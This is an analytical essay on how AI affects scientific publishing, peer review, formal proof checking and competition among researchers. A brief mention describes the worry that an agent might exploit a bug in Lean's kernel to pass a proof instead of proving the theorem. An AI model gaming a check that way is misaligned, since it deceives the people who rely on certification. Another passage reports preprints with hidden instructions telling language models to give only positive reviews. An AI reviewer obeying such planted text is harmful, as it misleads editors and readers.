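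Submissions kept rising after the cap came in. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September. The cap may still have had some effect, because October is usually busier than September and the rule only affects people who would submit more than two papers. If 1,000 people had each submitted six papers in September, the cap would have cut 4,000 papers, a tenth of the total, and growth at the recent rate would replace them in less than four months.

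Large teams can easily avoid the limit of two papers a month because it applies to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Five colleagues who take turns can post ten papers a month, and a particle-physics collaboration with hundreds of members would hardly be affected. A mathematician who works alone can post at most 24 papers a year, though almost no one needed to post more than that before AI.

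Avasthi objects that arXiv has made the amount of science that enters the record depend on how much time its volunteers have. Rejected papers also count towards the cap, so one rejection uses up half of a month's allowance. The cap could seriously constrain someone whose agents run analyses overnight and produce sound results every few days. But that person can still post the work on a website or another server, so the cap makes the results harder to find without stopping the research.

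Earlier restrictions also fell hardest on the people who use or study AI most. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. The Decoder reports that arXiv may extend this rule to other fields if they see similar waves of AI-generated papers. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025, as Price reports in *Repositories* (2026). Restrictions like these increase as more people use AI, whereas habit and distrust usually fade. Philosophers and historians may later face submission limits that they don't have now.

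Funders have the same problem with applications. NIH (2025) found that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since September 2025 it has accepted no more than six a year, including renewals and resubmissions, from each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project). NIH also won't treat an application as original if AI substantially developed any section of it, and it can cut off funding if it detects this after making an award. NIH's notice doesn't define "substantially". UCSF investigators have to certify that they complied, according to the university's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

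The limit of six applications probably reduces research very little. NIH expects it to affect relatively few investigators, and the number of grants depends on the budget. If a funder can afford 1,000 grants and AI doubles applications from 5,000 to 10,000, the success rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the same amount of research goes ahead. The rule on AI-written text may reduce research more, because an application can take weeks to write and honest applicants lose much of the time AI would save them.

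### When papers outgrow reviewing time

Suppose submissions to a journal double every two years, as arXiv's did, while the total time its reviewers can give grows by 5% a year. After n years, the time available for each paper is

1.05ⁿ / 2^(n/2)

times what it was at the start.

| Years | Submissions | Total reviewing time | Time per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 110 | 55% |
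| 4 | 400 | 122 | 30% |
| 6 | 800 | 134 | 17% |

A paper that once got six hours of a reviewer's attention gets 3.3 hours after two years and 1.8 after four. This would matter less if the extra papers came from new researchers, who could also review. But Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author, and an author who uses AI to write three times as many papers doesn't have three times as many hours for reviewing.

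Reviewers will miss more errors if they read faster, but a queue will form if they keep spending six hours on each review. A journal that could just keep up with 1,000 submissions a year at the start would have a backlog of about 1,260 papers after two years, which would take its reviewers nearly 14 months to clear even if no more arrived. Editors could instead reject more papers without sending them to reviewers, but they might then rely on an author's name or university, which would hurt newcomers. arXiv has already moved a little in this direction. Since January 2026, a new author has needed an endorsement from an established one, whereas an academic e-mail address used to be enough.

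The remaining option is to let AI do some of the reviewing. In this example, AI would have to save reviewers 45% of their time after two years and 70% after four to keep standards the same.

### Evidence on AI reviewing

Publishers already use AI for the simpler checks. Springer Nature used it on more than 1.5 million papers in 2025, according to Research Information's *Springer Nature expands use of AI across publishing workflows*. The publisher has nearly 60 tools for jobs such as screening manuscripts and looking for signs of misconduct, and people still oversee the process.

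AI can also make human reviews better. In 2025 the organisers of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, ran a randomised trial in which a language model commented on about 20,000 draft reviews, pointing out vague criticisms and possible misreadings. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and the revised versions were longer. This helps authors but gives reviewers more work, so it doesn't help a journal that is short of reviewers' time.

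It is harder to establish whether AI can replace a reviewer. A Stanford-led team compared comments by GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, with human reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals. About 31% of GPT-4's points also appeared in a given human review, and the overlap between two human reviewers was about 29%. Reviewers agree with each other so little that matching their level of agreement is an easy test. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models are probably much better at finding errors in proofs and code. Whether they can judge which findings matter is harder to test, because experts disagree about that.

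Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. In 2025 journalists at the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found preprints with hidden instructions telling language models to give only positive reviews. Publishers can screen for such crude tricks. A more lasting worry is that many journals might rely on the same model. An error it tends to miss would then get past all of them, whereas human reviewers, who also miss a great deal, don't all miss the same things.

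### Which fields can go round journals

Bans on AI authors and requirements to disclose AI use hardly slow research, and so far they have barely slowed publication. Submission caps and restrictions on AI reviewing do slow publication, most of all where the number of papers is growing fastest. Slower publication slows research only when other scientists need the paper to start their own work. Funders' rules can affect research more directly, since a laboratory without a grant can't run its experiments.

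Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists rarely have to wait for a journal, because they read each other's preprints. A mathematician can also check a proof in Lean without asking an editor. Economists circulate working papers for years before publication, so a slow journal delays an economist's promotion more than other economists' work. AI companies depend on journals least. OpenAI published its study of scientists' messages itself, and a company can use a better training method without telling anyone outside the company.

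Medical researchers have fewer ways to bypass journals. A drug company can send its trial data to a regulator without publishing a paper, but doctors and the committees that write treatment guidelines rely heavily on journals. If peer review slows down, patients may wait longer for a treatment that works. In the humanities, many scholars need a book from a respected press to get a permanent job, and few regularly read preprints. Editors in those fields who wanted to hold back AI-assisted work could therefore do so for much longer than editors in mathematics could.

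## How disciplines decide what counts as a result

Other researchers decide whether to believe a paper's result and build on it, though editors can delay the paper. They first want someone to check the result using a method their field trusts. AI can greatly reduce the work of producing results, but a field can accept them only as fast as it can check them, and AI may not make checking any easier.

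Suppose each attempt at a result takes p hours to produce and c hours to check, and a share q of attempts turn out to be right. If the check catches every mistake, each sound result costs

(p + c) / q

hours. In the table, a person needs 100 hours to produce each attempt and AI cuts this to one hour.

| Who produces it | Check takes 10 hours | Check takes 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A person, right half the time | 220 | 400 |
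| AI, right half the time | 22 | 202 |
| AI, right one time in ten | 110 | 1,010 |

If AI is as accurate as a person, each sound result takes a tenth of the effort it did before in the field with the quick check, but about half in the field with the slow check. If AI is right only one time in ten, the field with the slow check is worse off than without AI. Researchers in that field have good reason to be wary, even if outsiders think they are just being conservative.

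Disciplines accept different checks on a result. Mathematicians want a proof, chemists want a sample, and historians want other specialists to read the sources. Disciplines also differ over who deserves credit, whether a result counts if no person understands it, and how to regard machine-written text. These norms needn't change together. A mathematician may accept an AI's proof within a day and still complain that it is badly written, leaves out earlier work and gives her no new insight.

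### A day for the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half. Yet mathematicians certified it as correct the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They checked four things. The hypothesis was stated correctly, because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a version that experts had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem the code proved matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

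The checks take little computation. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took just over three minutes on 64. Anyone with a computer that has about 50 gigabytes of memory could repeat the faster check without knowing any number theory.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, which relied on long computer calculations. A panel of human referees spent about four years on it and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project that finished a formal proof in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and reliability.

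The one-day certification also depended on years of preparation. Lean dates from 2013, and volunteers had spent years building Mathlib. The fastest checker, however, was only a few months old. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has never seen an agent try this without being asked to, but he wrote the new checker, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

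### A month for Yang–Mills

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains that it belongs to a type of theory Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954. Physicists used the quantum theory for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had found a proof.

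Five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, agreed to check the proof before its release. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the problem. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking that the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that mathematicians were meanwhile pressing the committee to publish the material, which included a 1,147-page informal proof. The committee released the Lean version a week later.

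In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as its test was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. They devised stronger tests, and the proof passed. They also complained that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier work it built on.

This probably took a month rather than a day mainly because Mathlib had no vetted statement of the problem. A computer can check a proof, but people have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted, and few people could do that for Yang–Mills. Norms about releasing such work are also unsettled. The committee eventually published everything else OpenAI had sent, marked as unassessed, and said that physicists as a community should decide whether to hold back future results.

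These two cases show that mathematicians can accept AI's results almost at once when they already trust the check, but they don't show whether a field can adopt a new kind of check as quickly.

### What formal checking leaves undone

A valid proof of the wrong statement is easy to mistake for a success. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw the code might well have assumed it did.

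Mathematicians are building institutions to catch such mismatches. In August, a registry of Lean-verified results opened for submissions (Tao, 2026, *Palomar*). Individual mathematicians can also do more of the checking themselves. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

Formal checking doesn't settle who deserves credit. Lean records which theorems a proof uses but not who thought of the approach. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company took advice from a group at the Institute for Advanced Study and then drew up procedures for citing and revising the papers in its October release. A few weeks later, the committee still found fault with the credits in the Yang–Mills proof.

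Understanding a result also takes longer than certifying it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) offers a guide written with the help of three companies' AI systems. Two days after the proof came out, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove. AI may sometimes help here too. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who found most of OpenAI's October papers hard to read, even for experts, but knew of someone who had asked Claude for a clearer version of one and got it.

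How much it matters that people understand a proof depends on what they want from the theorem. Many papers in number theory prove results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those results would become unconditional if a proof of the hypothesis were certified, even if nobody understood it. But a mathematician who hoped to use the proof's ideas on another problem would still need an explanation. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warn that doing it as fast as possible would probably cause lasting damage.

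### Theoretical physics without a proof checker

Physicists have no equivalent of Lean for their deepest questions. The theorist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published, each about a day's work for a leading expert. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the best models solved about 60% of them in September 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90%. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*, from the Chinese science outlet Guokr (果壳, 2026), puts the final score at 49 out of 50 and adds that the model found mistakes in the human answers.

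Raju could mark these problems because he had answers to compare them with. Guokr reports that some researchers have also used the model to develop new proposals about quantum gravity, which no experiment or computer can currently verify. Physicists can therefore use AI's calculations immediately but have no accepted way to judge its theories. Malone (2026) also asks, in *AI's black box problem*, what happens if AI produces correct physics that people don't understand.

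### Social science: rerunning the analysis

Quantitative social scientists often check a paper by rerunning its code on its data. Coding agents could make this much less work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) built a test of 221 tasks for these agents. According to *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026), a guide for programmers, the tasks came from 54 papers in four disciplines. The test used only studies that were either fully reproducible or impossible to reproduce because data were missing, so broken code in the original study couldn't explain an agent's failure.

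Reproducing a result shows that the numbers follow from the data and code, but not that the researcher chose a sensible analysis. In an experiment published in 2018, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and 20 of them found a statistically significant effect. An AI agent can try hundreds of defensible analyses overnight, and a researcher can then leave out all but the one that worked. Peer reviewers have to judge whether the result depends on the choice of analysis, which is the part of the check that takes the most work.

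Social scientists seem aware of the problem. In Anthropic's May 2026 study of coding agents, 88% of respondents gave a score above 5 out of 10 when asked whether AI makes social scientists more productive at writing publishable papers. But 70% were more optimistic about this productivity than about AI's effect on their field as a whole. The respondents were volunteers, and other social scientists are probably less enthusiastic.

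The same study found that people who used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over six months than others in their discipline and career stage, but hadn't submitted more papers to journals. This fits the idea that checking limits output, since working papers don't need a referee's approval. However, the delay came before any referee saw the papers, so the cause would have to be the researchers' own checking and polishing. The agents were also new, and early adopters may have been more productive anyway.

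### Laboratory and clinical research: making it and testing it

In materials science, a predicted compound doesn't count for much until someone makes it. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) reports that GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and that outside researchers had made 736 of them. That is about one in 3,000. A laboratory that made one a day would need about 6,000 years to make them all.

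Robots can speed up the work, but chemists have to trust how the robots identify what they have made. In 2023 an automated laboratory in Berkeley, the A-Lab, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Its software made it easy to identify the compounds from X-ray data, but chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop did not accept the identifications. They re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. In many cases, they argued, the software had mistaken a known compound with randomly arranged atoms for a new one with a regular arrangement.

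Clinical trials are the accepted check for a drug, and their cost depends on what doctors already know about it. Channing and Ghosh give two examples. BenevolentAI used AI to suggest baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Doctors already knew a good deal about its safety, and American regulators authorised it within a year. Insilico Medicine used AI to design a new drug, ISM001-055, and had to start with basic safety tests. The drug has had positive results in a phase II trial, but regulators usually want a larger trial before they approve a drug.

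Laboratory scientists also tend to want an explanation as well as a prediction. A biologist may want to know which interactions keep a protein stable so that she can alter it, while a machine-learning researcher may be satisfied with a high score on a standard test. Channing and Ghosh describe a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately without learning Newton's law of gravity. Such a model might fail on a new solar system, so scientists want an explanation partly because it gives them a better way to check the model.

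### History: reading the sources

Other specialists test a historian's interpretation by reading the book, looking up its sources and arguing about it in reviews, often for years. Checking a single footnote may require a trip to an archive. Since checking can take nearly as long as the original research, AI that wrote plausible history in an hour would save little time, and might slow the field down if it invented sources.

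Historians also have more reason than chemists to care who wrote the text, because much of a historian's contribution is the argument on the page, while a chemist's paper reports an experiment done elsewhere. This may be one reason why arts and humanities researchers were the most likely in Research Agenda's survey to say they never use AI.

Humanities scholars accept AI's work quickly when they have a good way to check it. In 2023 two students, working separately, trained AI models to detect ink inside a carbonised scroll from Herculaneum, and both found the Greek word for purple. Papyrologists could compare the two readings and examine the images to judge the letters for themselves, and they still interpreted the text.

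### Does citing AI research bring recognition?

One way to measure a field's attitude to AI is to see how often its researchers cite work that draws on AI. In *Translating AI into scientific impact* (July 2026), Tan, Chen and Bu examined about 12.8 million papers published between 2000 and 2024 by researchers at 360 institutions with established AI groups, leaving out computer science. They recorded whether each paper cited any AI research, what share of its references were to AI research, and how many citations it received over a period of up to five years. Their model controlled for year, field, document type, reference list length, team size and the first author's record.

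Papers that cited any AI research received about 6.5% more citations than similar papers that cited none. When the model also included the share of references that were AI papers, this difference fell to about 3%, and each additional ten percentage points in that share was associated with about 6% more citations. The increase got smaller as the share grew. In the version of the model that allowed for this, predicted citations peaked when AI papers made up roughly 56% of the references.

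Individual fields differ widely from these averages. Papers that cited any AI research received more citations in engineering, philosophy and sociology, but fewer in several other fields. Papers with a higher share of AI references received more citations in many fields, but fewer in engineering, economics and materials science. Engineering papers therefore seem to gain citations from some connection to AI, but to lose them if they depend on it too heavily.

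References to AI research, like keyword searches, are a poor guide to who uses AI, since an economist whose agent cleaned the data has no reason to cite any. In Anthropic's survey, economists were the heaviest users of coding agents, yet economics papers with a higher share of AI references tend to receive fewer citations. Citation counts also measure attention, and a fashionable paper can be cited many times before anyone has checked it. Tan and colleagues show that fields differ in how they reward a visible connection to AI, but they can't determine how much of the difference is due to norms and how much to the quality of the papers.

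### The argument that discovery is a social problem

Channing and Ghosh argue that social and institutional obstacles often limit AI in science more than technical ones do. Universities and funders reward papers and new models more than datasets, although a good dataset stays useful for much longer. Researchers so have little incentive to put data into a common format, which leaves AI systems with less usable data to learn from. Machine-learning researchers and laboratory scientists also disagree about what success means, and funding goes to many narrow applications rather than to computing problems that many fields share.

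Protein folding is a good example of a field that agreed on how to judge results. Since 1994 biologists have run CASP, a regular contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have solved but not yet published. CASP gave everyone the same easy, trusted check, so when AlphaFold won by a wide margin in 2020, biologists didn't have to argue about whether it worked. Other fields could organise similar contests without any advance in AI.

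But CASP also depended on decades of expensive laboratory work, which supplied the structures used to train and test AlphaFold. A field copying it would need money and instruments as well as agreement. Channing and Ghosh themselves say that AI suits problems with plentiful data, repeatable experiments and clear measures of success. Some fields could create these conditions if they were better organised, but others, such as the study of a single revolution, could not.

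### Do norms simply follow usefulness?

A sceptic might say that norms have little effect of their own, because researchers drop them once a tool is useful enough. Many mathematicians were uneasy when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, but their successors accepted 17 million lines of Lean code in a day. Biologists who had resisted preprints adopted AlphaFold with little objection.

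This objection is partly right, but a result's usefulness depends on checking it. An unverified proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been of little use, however good the model that wrote it. Usefulness alone also can't easily explain the history of preprints, unless they were worth much less to biologists than to physicists. The theoretical physics example doesn't settle the matter, because questions about quantum gravity are harder than Raju's problems both to answer and to check.

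An experiment could isolate the effect of norms about AI-written text on referees' scores. Editors could send referees the same paper and tell a random half that AI had drafted it. Because the paper would be equally useful in both cases, any difference in scores would come from the referees' attitudes.

Mathematics offers a natural test of how the effort of checking affects the use of AI's results. Mathlib has vetted definitions for only some areas of mathematics, but the same AI models work on the other areas too. If mathematicians build on AI's theorems sooner in the areas that Mathlib covers, even when the theorems are equally important, then checking matters separately from usefulness. In laboratory fields, timing could provide a similar test. If chemists or doctors started to use AI's results more after a better model came out, with the accepted checks unchanged, that would support the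 sceptic. If they did so after a journal or regulator accepted an easier check, with the same models available, that would show that the norm had been limiting their use of the results.

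## Competition for jobs, grants and priority

A chemist who distrusts AI loses little by avoiding it as long as her rivals avoid it too. Once one of them uses it to publish more, she may lose the next job to him, whatever her field thinks of machine-written papers. The Schumpeterian argument that competition overcomes friction depends on AI helping researchers win jobs, grants and priority, and on their winning these by means that AI can improve.

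### An adoption game

Suppose two researchers want the same post, which is worth 100 to each. Each one's chance of getting it equals their share of the papers the two publish. AI triples a researcher's papers, but using it takes money, training and effort worth 10. The table shows what a researcher can expect.

| | Rival doesn't adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher doesn't adopt | 50 | 25 |
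| Researcher adopts | 65 | 40 |

A lone adopter writes three quarters of the papers and expects 75 − 10 = 65, while the rival expects 25. If both adopt, each writes half the papers but has spent 10 on adopting, so each expects 50 − 10 = 40. Adopting raises a competitor's expected return by 15 whatever the rival does, so both adopt, and each expects 40 instead of the 50 they would expect if neither had adopted.

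Both would gain from a ban that worked, but each would also gain 15 by breaking it. The ban works only if the expected penalty, the chance of being caught times the resulting loss, exceeds 15. If an offender who is caught loses 100, the value of the post, the field has to catch more than 15% of offenders. If it catches only 1%, the penalty has to exceed 1,500. Few fields could manage either, since it is hard to prove that AI wrote a text and many reviewers already ignore the bans that apply to them.

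The result also depends on how much AI raises output. If it multiplies a researcher's papers by k, the gain from adopting is

100 × (k − 1) / (2(k + 1)) − 10

which is 15 when k is 3 and zero when k is 1.5. At this cost, a tool that raised output by less than half wouldn't be worth adopting.

More rivals don't always mean more pressure to adopt AI. If ten researchers compete for one post, each starts with a 10% chance, and the first to adopt AI raises hers to 25%. Later adopters gain less. If the cost of adopting is equivalent to 10 percentage points, adoption stops after four researchers, because a fifth would gain only 9.4 points. If the cost fell to the equivalent of 6 points, all ten would adopt.

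### Do AI users get ahead?

The largest study of this question is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in January 2026. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model trained to recognise AI research from titles and abstracts, they identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75%. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI took 7.33 years to lead a project, as measured by appearing as a paper's last author, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't.

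AI may have caused none of these differences. A well-funded laboratory with programmers and large datasets would publish a lot even without AI, and it can also adopt AI more easily. The career comparison may also widen the gap because it counted anyone who had published an AI paper as a user, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. Suppose AI had no effect on productivity and every paper had a 0.75% chance of using it. A researcher with 10 papers would then have a 7% chance of counting as a user, and one with 30 papers a 20% chance. If half of all researchers had 10 papers and half had 30, users would average 24.7 papers and non-users 19.2, a gap of 28%.

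That is far less than a threefold gap, though real publication records are more unequal than those in this example. The advantage also remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. They say they can't fully establish cause and effect, and most of the AI in the papers they studied was older machine learning, not language models. But a correlation may be enough for the argument about competition, because a doctoral student who sees AI users promoted sooner may copy them without waiting for proof.

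*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the output of researchers who adopted language models with that of similar researchers who did not, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. It identifies AI-assisted abstracts by their vocabulary and dates adoption from an author's first such paper. It excludes the core AI subfields, where the number of papers was rising anyway.

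| Preprint server | Main fields | Increase in output after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 52.9% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 59.8% |

Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, 43% on arXiv and about 89% on each of the other two servers. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN. This suggests that the models of the time helped mainly by making English easier to write. It may also explain why the increase was smallest on arXiv, since a mathematics paper contains less prose than a law paper.

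Kusumegi and colleagues dated adoption from an author's first paper flagged as AI-assisted, which exaggerated these increases. An author is more likely to have a paper flagged in a month with many papers. If the detector flagged 15% of papers at random, a month with one paper would have a 15% chance of containing a flagged one, and a month with four papers would have a 48% chance. The month before the first flag, which served as the baseline, can't contain any flagged papers, so it tends to be a month with few papers. Output then seems to rise after "adoption" even if nothing has changed. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed this in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* by repeating the analysis with meaningless flags. When they dated adoption from the first abstract to contain "data", "paper" or "find", output rose by about as much as it did with an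 AI detector.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the distortion is real but too small to explain the whole increase. They identified AI users on arXiv from their 2023 papers, then compared these users' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. It had risen by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was. This comparison has no control group, so some of the rise could reflect a general increase in submissions. Their most cautious estimate, which uses a control group, is about 7%. They don't claim that AI caused any of these increases.

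In the adoption game, a 25% increase in papers would be worth only 5.6 and a 17% increase only 4, so neither would justify a cost of 10. But having a chatbot edit a paper costs almost nothing compared with the value of a job, so even a small advantage could make people adopt it. The data also stop in mid-2024, before coding agents were common. A threefold increase, as in the game, is easier to imagine with agents, which can run the analysis as well as write it up.

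### Competition for grants

Funders may reward AI use too, though unevenly. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied confidential grant applications from two large American universities to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports much of the country's basic research outside medicine. They compared each investigator's applications with one another, so differences in talent between investigators couldn't explain the results. Applications at the 75th percentile of AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to win NIH funding than those at the 25th. At NSF they found no significant difference.

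This correlation may not be causal, since an investigator might use AI more on the applications she cares about most. If the advantage is real, investigators who obey NIH's 2025 rule against applications substantially developed by AI would have a lower chance of a grant than those who don't, as in the game, unless NIH catches enough offenders.

### Where rivalry is weak

In the game, only the number of papers matters. Suppose instead that papers account for a share w of the decision and the two candidates are equal on everything else. The benefit of adopting falls from 25 to 25w, which is less than the cost of 10 when w is below 40%. A history department that hires mainly on the quality of one book may well be below that level. Tenured professors also have less to gain, because they already have the post. This could explain why tenured social scientists in Anthropic's survey used coding agents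 less, but age and training could explain it equally well. Sociologists told Alvero and colleagues that they felt little pressure to adopt AI.

Delayed rewards have a similar effect. Someone who discounts the future by 10% a year values the benefit of 25 at less than 10 if the post is ten years away. A scholar who needs a decade to finish a book therefore has less reason to learn a new tool this year than a postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends in the spring.

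Adoption can differ a great deal even within a discipline. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that AI influenced 34.6% of abstracts in construction journals in 2025 but only 12.9% in geotechnical journals, which cover soil and rock. Geotechnical journals may take longer to review papers, which would make the same rate of adoption show up later. The two groups may also differ in their ties to industry and in how many authors write in a second language. The study can't separate these explanations.

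A collective ban on AI tools can survive competitive pressure if colleagues can see how the work was done. For example, the group that controls a unique dataset could require everyone to analyse it on a monitored computer and cut off anyone who used a forbidden tool. Offenders would probably be caught and would lose access to data they couldn't get elsewhere. A ban on using AI to draft essays at home would be harder to sustain, because offenders would be unlikely to be caught and wouldn't lose anything irreplaceable.

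Researchers can also keep slow habits more easily in fields with little commercial interest. If university chemists are slow to test a promising material, a company may test it first, but companies don't compete with specialists in Hittite grammar. Money may matter less than this difference suggests, though. Within the natural sciences, Hao and colleagues found that AI use on a topic was almost unrelated to its funding priority or earlier impact, and that the amount of available data mattered much more. Competition may therefore do little to spread AI to topics with little data.

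### Rivalry between countries and companies

Countries and companies also compete to lead in science, which can put pressure on institutions that have no rival at home. A drug company can run its early trials in a country that approves them sooner, so a slow regulator may lose research even though it has no domestic rival. Companies also have reason to hurry because patents usually go to whoever files first. AI companies' promises give governments more reason to compete. MIT FutureTech quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI predicting "the discovery of all of physics".

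Wealthy countries publish the most AI-based research per person, but Castro-Torres and colleagues found that it makes up the largest share of a country's research in a belt from Indonesia to Algeria. A country trying to catch up may have more to gain from a new method than one whose scientists already lead with the old ones.

### What competition speeds up

Whether faster adoption speeds up discovery depends on what researchers compete for. Suppose two mathematicians race to prove the same theorem, and each has a small, constant chance of finding the proof in any given week. If AI triples that chance, a lone adopter wins three times out of four, so the payoffs are the same as in the game. When both adopt, each is again 10 worse off, but the proof arrives in a third of the time on average. When researchers compete on the number of papers, everyone else may have more to read and gain nothing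 from it. Competition for priority benefits a field most when others can quickly check who has succeeded, as they can with a proof in Lean.

AI could also make each paper less thorough, even if it makes no mistakes. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) model a researcher who explores an idea, learns how valuable it is, and then either drops it or develops it into a paper. She stops improving the paper once another week on it would add less than a week spent on new projects. If AI speeds up exploration or the routine work of preparing a manuscript, she can get more out of a week on new projects, so she stops improving the current paper sooner.

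Suppose a researcher needs six months of exploration and routine work for each paper, and each further month she spends improving it adds 63% of the value it still lacks. She produces the most value per year by spending 2.2 months on improvement, which brings each paper to 89% of its full value. If AI cuts the six months to two, she should spend only 1.5 months on improvement and stop at 78%. She then finishes 3.4 papers a year instead of 1.5, and the total value of her yearly work doubles. Less thorough papers can therefore produce more progress overall, if other scientists can keep up with reading more than twice as many.

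The effect varies with the step that AI speeds up. Faster exploration makes researchers more selective about what they publish. Duede and colleagues expect this in some technical fields. Faster writing and analysis lead researchers to publish projects they would once have dropped, which may happen more in disciplines based on fieldwork. Papers become more thorough only when AI speeds up the improvement stage.

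#### Is research becoming narrower?

Researchers who compete for quick results may crowd into topics where AI already works. Hao and colleagues mapped papers by similarity of subject and found that batches of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that their authors were working in parallel rather than building on each other's results. Hao and colleagues link the narrowing to AI's concentration on topics with plenty of data.

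Whole fields haven't clearly narrowed since language models arrived. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed almost constant in mathematics and physics. In computer science it had been falling since well before 2022, and if anything the fall has slowed slightly. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but mostly because journals had added standard passages, such as statements of licences and authors' roles.

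These findings are consistent with those of Hao and colleagues, who compared AI papers with other papers, because AI papers made up less than 1% of their sample, too few to change the variety of a whole field much. Grant applications may give an earlier warning, because they describe research that hasn't been done yet. Qian and colleagues found that applications with more AI involvement were closer in content to projects the same agency had funded the year before. Wording alone doesn't seem to explain this, since old abstracts they had a language model rewrite stayed about as distinctive as the originals.

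#### More papers and slower progress

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Could AI slow science?* that publishing too many papers can slow a field's progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but in their view progress stayed constant or slowed. For instance, in 1970 about 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize had been published in the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. Scientists who compared prizewinning discoveries from different decades also didn't rate the later ones as clearly more important, despite the huge growth in funding and staff.

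If AI increases the number of papers, new work may become harder to notice. A scientist who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000. If AI raises the total to 3,000, she can read one in 15, and she will probably choose those by people she has heard of. Kapoor and Narayanan cite work by Chu and Evans arguing that researchers in large fields keep citing the same famous papers because it is hard for new ideas to get noticed. Researchers who need to publish often then have good reason to avoid unusual projects, which may take years and yield a single paper.

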